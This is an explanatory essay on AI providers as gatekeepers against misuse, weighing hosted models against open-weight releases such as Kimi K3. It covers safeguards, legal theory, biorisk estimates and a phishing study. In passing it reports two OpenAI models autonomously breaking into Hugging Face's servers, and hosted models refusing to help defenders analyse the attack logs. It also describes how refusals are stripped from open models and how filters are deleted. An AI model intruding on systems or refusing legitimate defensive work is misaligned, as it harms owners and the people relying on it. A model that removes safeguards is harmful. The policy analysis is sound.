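# AI developers as gatekeepers of harmful uses: what an accountable provider achieves

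## How people get access to AI models, and who can stop them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models can act as gatekeepers against harmful uses. A gatekeeper can prevent someone else from doing harm by withholding a service that person needs, as a pharmacist does by refusing a forged prescription. People disagree about how well AI companies do this and whether they should do it at all. Some think capable models do less harm when people use them through a known company that can monitor use, refuse requests, ban users and be held accountable for its decisions. Others defend open access to the models themselves, and a third group trusts companies only to the extent that public rules bind them.

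Much of the dispute stems from the fact that a trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, can keep that file on its own servers and let people send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). ChatGPT and Claude are hosted in this way. The developer can instead publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files, free for anyone to download, adapt and run.

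Large models need expensive machines, which somewhat limits who can run them. Willison (2026), who blogs about model releases, gave the size of the K3 file as 1.56 terabytes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced a graphics chip with 141 gigabytes of memory at about $32,000. Just holding K3 in memory would take twelve of these chips, which would cost about $380,000. But people can rent such hardware, and the paper also notes that some small models run on a personal computer.

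Misuse means deliberately using a model to harm others, for instance to run a fraud, write malicious code or plan an attack. A model's usefulness to such a person depends on its uplift, which is how much more they can do with it than with ordinary sources such as web search. Safeguards are the measures a provider takes against misuse. The provider is the organisation that runs the model and gives users access to it, and is often the developer.

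### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried it, including misleading news articles, online impersonation and automated spam. The company first published a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages, while selected partners studied the largest. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected the delay to limit who did so first and allow time for discussion.

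OpenAI released the full model that November. It reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on chosen text) to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. This is a large caveat because people were already running the earlier versions on their own machines, where OpenAI had no records to consult.

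In 2020, OpenAI changed course with GPT-3 and offered the model only through an interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could respond to misuse more easily than with a published model, where access "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". OpenAI approved customers individually. Before an application went live, staff asked who the end users would be and how the builder planned to deal with misuse. The company said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. Because the interface let OpenAI both police its users and charge them, its motives have been hard to separate since.

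In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that developers let people use a model in limited ways instead of giving them a copy. What he calls "use controls" are meant to prevent harmful use, while "modification and reproduction controls" are meant to stop users from getting round the restrictions by altering or copying the model. Use controls do little without the second kind, because a user who can retrain the model can remove any restrictions the developer built into it.

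The staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access, because OpenAI chose which files to share and when but could not control how people used them after release. Shevlane doubts that choosing what to disclose can ever separate good uses from bad, and gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate anything unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Structured access also doesn't settle who should write the rules. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* notes that OpenAI decided for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggests that a neutral third party or a government could decide instead.

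### One harmful request, step by step

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, have both described what they do about users who ask a hosted chatbot to help plan an attack, for example on a local official. Both companies' accounts describe how their systems should work, and neither includes failure rates.

A user first needs an account. The help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection cover identity verification, age assurance and a separate verification programme for cybersecurity work. A provider can also use tiered access, reserving its stronger or less restricted models for users it has identified and approved.

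When a user asks for help with violence, the model itself should decline. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The company still wants the model to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes, without operational detail, and concedes that the line can be subtle.

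A user may find a wording that gets past the model's refusal, so providers also use automatic filters. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside each conversation, which are versions of Claude set up to detect particular kinds of violation as they happen. If a classifier flags a request for malicious code, for example, the system can add instructions to the standing text that steers the model's answers. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when the user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats.

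A more careful man would spread his plan over many innocent-looking questions. Providers use monitoring to catch this. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries together, which can expose a pattern that no single message contains. It also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity and monitors hacker forums. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts or conversations and trained staff then read them in context, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person intended.

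If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans any others the user has and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI can also ban a whole group of accounts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company removed a cluster of accounts that were promoting a supposed expert community based in Israel while hiding their Russian origin.

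OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of them from January to June 2026, all to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI also provides information at the authorities' request, and the same page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in those six months and 620 for other records. These counts show that OpenAI and the authorities are in frequent contact, but they don't measure how many crimes this prevented.

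If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, the provider can, as a last resort, restrict what it does or withdraw it for every user at once. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A provider that still holds the only copy of a model can reverse its decision to offer access.

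### What a download leaves in place

Now give the same man an open-weight model on a machine that he controls.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and identity checks | Provider chooses whom to admit | None once the file is public |
| Trained refusal | Works, and the provider can improve it | Travels with the file, but the user can often remove it |
| Automatic filters | Run on the provider's servers | Run only if the user installs them |
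| Monitoring | Provider can examine use across accounts | Developer sees nothing |
| Ban | Provider closes the account | No account to close |
| Report to authorities | Provider has records to pass on | Developer has no records |
| Withdrawal | Provider can switch the model off | Developer can take down the page, but existing copies remain |

Once someone has downloaded a model, the only developer safeguards that remain are those built in during training. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that a malicious user who has the weights can often remove safeguards.

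A developer can also try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model, so that less depends on the model refusing harmful requests. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) was unusually frank for a launch post, but that nobody outside the company could check its benchmark figures until the weights came out. Restoring a missing skill is presumably harder than removing a refusal, because someone has to teach the model what it never learned. But Shevlane had already named that kind of retraining as a weakness of open release.

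Most users of open-weight models don't need to own the hardware, because other companies will run the models for them. Such a company becomes the provider. Because it runs the model, it can check identities, filter requests and ban its own customers just as OpenAI can, even if the developer has given up those powers.

### Being identifiable and keeping control

Arguments about "accountable companies" often conflate two properties that OpenAI and Anthropic both have. A party is identifiable if a court, regulator or newspaper can name it. It keeps control if it can still affect what happens the next time someone makes a harmful request. A party can have either property without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

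A company that serves its own model can monitor its users and cut them off. OpenAI's usual example is its work with Microsoft to cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI argued in 2024 that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. That is right, but it leaves open what the hackers used afterwards. A provider also has less control when another business stands between it and the user. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* page warns firms that build on Claude that they may lose access if they break its terms, and advises them to assign an ID to each of their users. Firms don't have to pass those IDs on to Anthropic, so Anthropic may know which firm is using Claude but not which person.

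A well-known company can give up control of its model, as Moonshot did. In late October 2026 it offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and interface and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Until it released them, it controlled access to the model, as OpenAI does. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November. Moonshot can still ban people from its own service, and journalists can still ask it to justify the release, but it can no longer stop someone who has a copy. It can now be held accountable for decisions it has already made, such as what to leave out of training, and for whatever it publishes next.

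An anonymous reseller, or the unnamed owner of an unrestricted chatbot site, sees the requests come in and could refuse them, but has little reason to, since nobody knows whom to sue or shame. Solaiman and colleagues describe a related case, deepfake apps that put a simple interface on top of image models. People have used these to make sexual images of others without consent, and minors have been among both the users and the victims. If the operator resells a hosted model, the model's provider can cut it off if it notices. If the operator runs an open-weight model, no provider can do this, but the police or a hosting firm could shut down the operator's server if they traced it.

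An abliterated model is an open-weight model from which someone has deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. People can download the altered file and run it without a provider's server. An account other than Moonshot's has posted one on Hugging Face under the title *Kimi K3 Abliterated*. The accompanying text lists safety research among the intended uses and includes a warning against unsupervised use in consumer products, but nobody can enforce either. Moonshot cannot recall the altered copy or the original. Hugging Face, a known company, can delete the page, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can post it somewhere else.

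## The case for a known and accountable provider

People who favour hosted models want somebody to be able to notice when a person is using a model to do harm, and to have a reason to act on it. A company that runs its own model meets both conditions, but nobody does when someone runs a downloaded model at home. Supporters accept that providers miss some misuse, but they think it is better to catch some of it than none.

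### From seeing misuse to answering for it

A provider's records let it judge a user by more than one message. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that a question about how best to hack a network could come from a criminal or from a professional looking for weaknesses to repair. A single request rarely shows which, so they suggest that providers investigate or restrict users who repeatedly produce suspicious material.

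Having noticed a problem, the provider can shut the user out. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, contrasts this with open models, to which bad actors "have access by default". (The essay's writer is no enemy of open models and calls them a public good.)

The provider can also fix a fault for every user at once. When xAI released Grok 3 in 2025, people found that it would give recipes for chemical weapons and help plan assassinations, and the company hurried to change the model's behaviour. This example comes from a comment on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a LessWrong post by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The commenter pointed out that xAI would not have had this option if Grok 3 had been an open model.

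What the provider learns can also help other people. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a company could make its model's text traceable to the user who generated it, so that police with a warrant could identify that user. This might deter some would-be misusers, who would expect to be refused, caught or reported. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on misuse they have found, which other companies can learn from. If the safeguards turn out to be hopeless, the provider can withdraw the model.

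A provider can do these things, but it may not. It could keep the records and never look at them. The argument therefore also requires that outsiders can make the company act. A provider has a name, so a journalist or regulator knows whom to ask. It has assets, so a court can make it pay, and it has customers who may leave. *The Challenge of Holding Big Business Accountable*, a law review article, sets out the theory that the public is more likely to find out about a large corporation's misconduct and that the corporation has more to lose in damages and reputation, though it goes on to question how far this holds. Anderljung and Hazell give an example from American banking. Cardholders can challenge fraudulent charges above $50, so banks bear most of the loss from card fraud and have a reason to invest in preventing it.

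A developer that publishes its weights can also be a known company with assets and customers. The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, summarises an article arguing that AI developers can be liable for negligence in several ways, including through open-source releases. A court might therefore one day make Moonshot pay damages for a careless release, but the case for hosted models also depends on the company still controlling the model.

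### Kraakman's conditions

The legal theory behind this argument goes back to *Gatekeepers*, in which Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for cases where the third party can disrupt the misconduct by withholding its cooperation. Huang, whose University of Chicago dissertation builds on Kraakman's work, explains that the approach is appealing because it deters misconduct cheaply. Raising penalties has little effect on wrongdoers who have no money to pay them, and catching more wrongdoers is expensive. A bank or an accountant may be able to spot the misconduct earlier and at lower cost.

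Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four criteria that Kraakman set for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper. In plainer words:

- Ordinary penalties cannot deter the misconduct, and it is serious.
- Left to themselves, gatekeepers would do too little about it.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
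- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The worst misuse of AI easily meets the condition about penalties. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described most individual attackers as disturbed people whose behaviour is "unpredictable and irrational". The threat of prison probably does little to stop them, and punishment after a biological attack comes too late for the victims. A fraudster in a country whose police don't cooperate is also hard to deter. For milder misuse, such as a pupil handing in generated homework, the school can impose its own penalties, so Kraakman's reasoning doesn't justify enlisting the provider.

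The condition about incentives is awkward for companies that ask the public to trust them. Unless fear of scandal already makes AI companies careful enough, they need a legal duty, because good intentions are no substitute for one. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, describes product liability law as inconsistent when courts apply it to software. It also describes the law as leaving developers without "clear ex ante incentives", or reasons to prevent harm before it happens. Ramakrishnan (2026) adds that society relies heavily on developers to discover and reduce these risks, and that the threat of a later lawsuit is not enough to make them do it properly.

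Huang gives another reason to expect too little effort from gatekeepers. A gatekeeper with a duty to block wrongdoing gets into trouble mainly when someone catches a wrongdoer it let through, so if the police catch few, it has less to fear and spends less on prevention. This probably applies fairly strongly to AI providers, since a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it.

Detection takes a provider little extra effort, because the requests already pass through its machines and software can read them. The job is still harder than an accountant's. As Zittrain explains, Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, and from chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence what it does. An AI provider acts as a bouncer when it checks identities and as a whistleblower when it calls the police.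 When it looks for hidden plans in millions of conversations, it acts as a chaperone, but it lacks an accountant's long acquaintance with the client.

A badly designed legal duty could lead companies to monitor use less. Zittrain recounts two American libel cases about online services. In 1991 CompuServe won because the court believed, wrongly, that it had no way to screen what users posted. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because it did screen posts, and acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive as a result. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute the next year. The AI equivalent would be a law that punished providers for failing to stop misuse they saw, but exempted developers that published their model weights and didn't see how the models were used.

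An AI provider does worst on the requirement that wrongdoers have no other supplier. A pharmacist's refusal matters because the next pharmacist will also refuse. But someone banned by OpenAI can download Kimi K3. According to ChinaTechNews's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), it rivals what Anthropic and OpenAI offer. Five months earlier, the LessWrong essay on open models had put the leading ones six to twelve months behind the best closed models.

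In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, but Zittrain found that the ruling had no practical impact on the spread of such software. The newest programs no longer depended on a central website or service that anyone could shut down. Zittrain expected the pressure to move to software developers, who might have to write programs that they could recall or modify after users had installed them. An AI developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall or modify the copies that users have downloaded.

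Supporters of gatekeeping can reply that a gate is useful even if some people get round it. Anderljung and Hazell concede that determined people might train their own models to design toxins, but they still want fewer people to be able to. This is a good answer if getting round the gate takes skill, but it is much weaker if people only have to download a model. Others rely on closed models' lead over open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested without much confidence that by the time a terrorist group could build a bioweapon with an open model, far stronger closed systems would probably find the group or limit the damage. The LessWrong essay, which quotes him, objects that this assumes worldwide surveillance, which no single country could realistically set up alone.

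### Amodei's statement of July 2026

A company can also respond to the problem of other suppliers by asking for rules that cover them too. Amodei did so on 27 July 2026, when the success of Kimi K3 had reportedly led some US officials to consider banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies had signed an open letter defending such models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei (2026) denied in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had ever advocated one.

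He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret.

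Amodei also worries that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems (aims that differ from what their makers intended). He thinks open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk here, because they are very hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. But a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is surely right, since someone planning an attack would ignore such a ban.

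Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He would require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed and whatever country they come from. The industry proposals he welcomed would exempt startups and universities with less capable models. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to it because AI-made biological weapons threaten China too.

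He also disagreed with the open letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions.

Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a hosted model could add filters, restrict who gets access and try again. The developer of an open-weight model could retrain it or leave out some of the data, but could not rely on safeguards that users can remove. A strict test would therefore stop some open releases but few hosted ones, even if the rule treated both alike. The plan also concedes that being a known company with control over its hosted model is not enough, since Anthropic would still need an outside test.

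### When a restriction is worth its cost

A test can show that a model is dangerous without showing that restricting it is worthwhile. Anderljung and Hazell use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the problem that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. They multiply two ratios.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

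Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm that a restriction prevents for each unit of legitimate value that it destroys. Above 1, the restriction does more good than damage, leaving aside what it costs to run. (The paper's prose gives the Targetedness Ratio the other way up in one place, but this is how the formula has it.)

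Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a misuse, and that a filter blocks 90% of misuses and 0.1% of legitimate requests. In ten million requests, it would block 90 misuses and about 10,000 legitimate requests. The filter is worthwhile only if the average misuse does more than about 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. That condition is easy to meet for a filter that blocks help with a pandemic virus, but not for one that blocks rude poems.

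Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer to limit the harm or punish the culprit later, when more facts are available. They favour restricting a capability when those measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and restricting it would disturb few legitimate users. Most of the restrictions they discuss may require the provider to host the model. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

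Their clearest case is toxins. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that proposes molecules for new drugs, and made it reward toxicity instead of penalising it. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. If such a program were available only through an interface, the provider could block the most toxic results, approve researchers who needed them and keep a log for the police. But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so others could presumably do the same. According to the paper, controls outside AI, such as screening orders at chemical synthesis companies, probably matter more.

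Anderljung and Hazell's framework leads them to favour different measures for image generation and for fraud. A word filter on an image generator may refuse a request for a swimmer doing the breast stroke but accept one for a horse lying in red liquid, and they expect such filters to produce "many more false positives than true positives". They prefer invisible watermarks that help social media platforms to recognise generated images. In spear phishing, a fraudster writes to a chosen victim while posing as someone trustworthy, and the text can look just like a marketing email. For this, they want the provider to log suspicious requests and investigate repeat offenders. A hosted model may therefore be useful against fraud mainly because the provider has a record of requests, even if the model seldom refuses fraudsters.

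### An estimate of deaths

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In a post written afterwards, Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that really could do this would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, with no deaths in most years and millions in a very few.

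COVID-19 killed around 30 million people by Greenblatt's count, and he thought open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or an average pandemic over three times as deadly. He expects a few extreme events to account for much of the total, which may explain the gap.

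Experts in a survey published in July 2025 gave a higher probability, but for a smaller event. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports the views of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The rise of 1.2 percentage points would match Greenblatt's total only if the average such epidemic killed about 8 million people.

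| Added yearly chance of an epidemic | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| 1.2% | 8.3 million | 100,000 |

The added chance depends mostly on how many people want to start a pandemic and are at least slightly competent, and nobody knows that number. A commenter on the post pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but thought a few attempts would be enough to justify probabilities this small. He also worried that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have.

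How much a model helps in practice matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* follows up a randomised trial that gave novices access to language models for laboratory work. Forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double, a much smaller increase than the gain in skill.

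Greenblatt was comparing a world with such open models to one with none, where hosted models have good safeguards. If those safeguards stopped only half of the added danger, publishing the weights would account for about 50,000 of the 100,000 deaths. Once one such model is public, the next has a much smaller marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of any single release. Greenblatt guessed that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thought that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could eliminate most of it, at least until models can help with advanced weapons research.

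*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's own account of the 2025 survey, gives some support to both approaches. Experts predicted that the risk would fall almost to its original level if governments required the strongest models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and also made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. This is encouraging for the gatekeeper argument, but the prediction covers all of these measures together, and screening by DNA suppliers, who are gatekeepers themselves, might account for most of the predicted reduction.

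Greenblatt did not conclude that people should campaign against open releases at this level, though he would not campaign for them either. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and thought that open models reduce this larger danger by letting outside researchers study them and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He judged that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths, which he called "a large tax in blood". One commenter doubted the benefit, having found that safety researchers hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt also said that open weights would matter much less if companies gave outside researchers better access. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely could accept his estimate of the deaths and firmly favor hosted models.

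### Who benefits

"Public benefit" in this argument means the harm to other people that a provider prevents by stepping in, minus what legitimate users lose. It doesn't depend on whether the provider is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company, such as Anthropic, whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public purpose named in its charter.

The losses from gatekeeping go beyond a few mistaken refusals. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises work in Kraakman's tradition for treating the people subject to gatekeeping as sources of misconduct and paying little attention to their rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in making companies police others on the state's behalf, but warns that a poorly designed system would create "an expansive area of unaccountable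 authority".

Laidlaw also notes that gatekeepers usually don't profit from the misconduct they could prevent. An AI provider earns a little from misusers until it bans them, but its larger conflict of interest is that it profits from controlling access to its models. Anthropic can use that control both to refuse a terrorist and to charge everyone else. One commenter under Greenblatt's post found it convenient that the leading AI companies, and employees with large shareholdings, agree that open models are so dangerous, and compared this to the US government's old attempts to restrict encryption.

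Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, and wrote that this "has never been my goal". Outsiders cannot verify his motives, but they can work out who would gain from his proposals. Opposing the ban goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, but tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, including those whose free models compete with Claude. These interests do not make his claims about monitoring or withdrawal false, since anyone can verify that a developer cannot recall a downloaded file. They are a better reason for caution about claims that only the company can check, such as how much misuse its safeguards stop.

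## The case for open access

Supporters of open access distrust any arrangement in which only a company can check whether its safeguards work. On 24 July 2026, dozens of technology companies made their case to US policymakers in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 triggered the letter. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says Microsoft shepherded the letter and thinks it was meant to prevent American limits on open-weight models.

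### The letter of July 2026

Much of the letter is about business. With open weights, a startup or a university can build on an advanced model without training one, use a small model for small jobs and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories concede the main objection, which is that a developer loses control of its model on release and altered versions are hard to trace. But they think a ban is the wrong response, because relying only on closed models is dangerous too.

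One danger they name is that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Something close to this had just happened in July, when Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company still didn't know which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models had done it, as Sherman recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). But OpenAI did come forward. If a stranger had carried out the attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

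The signatories also call a small number of closed models "single points of failure", because a breach at one provider could affect everyone who relies on it. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. At Hugging Face, for example, hosted models refused to analyse the attack because the logs were full of real attack code. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the episode and asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Hugging Face wrote more cautiously that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. A provider could also prevent such refusals by approving incident responders in advance.

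Giving attackers and defenders the same model may not help them equally. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test the research group ran in October 2026, in which GLM 5.3, a later Z.ai model, read security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and repaired these flaws, but an attacker only had to act before users received the update. Amodei's reply to the letter, published by Anthropic, raises the same doubt about biology. It cites Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines, to show how slow defence is even at its best.

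### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Someone who supports open access can admit that criminals use open models and still ask how much worse off this leaves everyone else. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that question into a method for assessing marginal risk. The baseline can be closed models or older technology, such as web search. (Their 25 authors included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, as well as many academics.)

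The paper applies the method's six steps to Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing and finds that the study described the threat clearly but left out most of the other steps. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) has since filled in some of the gaps with a far larger experiment, in which staff at a German university with 7,741 employees received test emails as part of the university's regular security training.

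The first step is to identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources. In this experiment, the attacker is an outsider who collects staff addresses, looks each one up with a search engine and has a model write a tailored email containing a link. He runs open-weight models on his own machine so that no provider can see what he is doing.

The next factor is the existing risk, meaning how much harm people already do without open models. Phishing, for example, is much older than chatbots. About 4% of the university's staff clicked on a generic email. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each victim, five reading and two writing, got 24 clicks from 100 emails.

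The third step is to ask what existing defences would stop. Kapoor and colleagues faulted the 2023 study for saying little about the protections built into email services. In the university test, the commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 attack emails. For the click test, the researchers arranged for the filter to let their messages through. The staff had also received training materials and knew that a test was coming.

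Only then does the fourth step ask what open models add.

| Type of email | Click rate | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | One text for everyone |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% | One text for everyone |
| Personal, written by open models | 10.0% | About 45 seconds of computing and $0.03 each |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 24.2% | Seven minutes each |

For 1,000 targets, the open models would produce about 100 clicks for $30, while the researcher would produce about 240 clicks in 117 hours of work. The models' emails are therefore less effective than a skilled person's but much cheaper. The comparison with generic emails somewhat overstates the models' advantage, because most people who got a generic email had no public information online. Among those who did have such information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked.

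The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could adapt. Czybik and colleagues recommend measures that work whoever wrote the email, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting what one stolen account can reach. Models may also help with detection. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97.25% of 381 emails, with no false alarms. The university's filter did far worse, but on a different set of emails.

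The experiment took place at one university with trained and forewarned staff, and clicking a phishing link doesn't always lead to a stolen password. More importantly, the experiment compared AI with no AI, not open models with hosted ones. In a small side trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets than the local models did. The researchers also used GPT-4o, a hosted model, to write the sample phishing emails on which they trained their local one. A fraudster who can get a hosted model to write phishing emails may therefore do better with it than with an open one. An open model's advantage for him is secrecy, and the value of that depends on how often providers catch people like him.

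The open models in this experiment were also small enough to fit together on a single graphics card, and anyone can already download them. Withholding the weights of the next Kimi model would therefore do almost nothing to prevent this kind of phishing.

### What the evidence showed in 2024 and what has changed

Kapoor and colleagues examined one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the danger, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

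They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. They favoured acting against the specially adapted versions and the places where people shared the images, since nobody could recall the models themselves.

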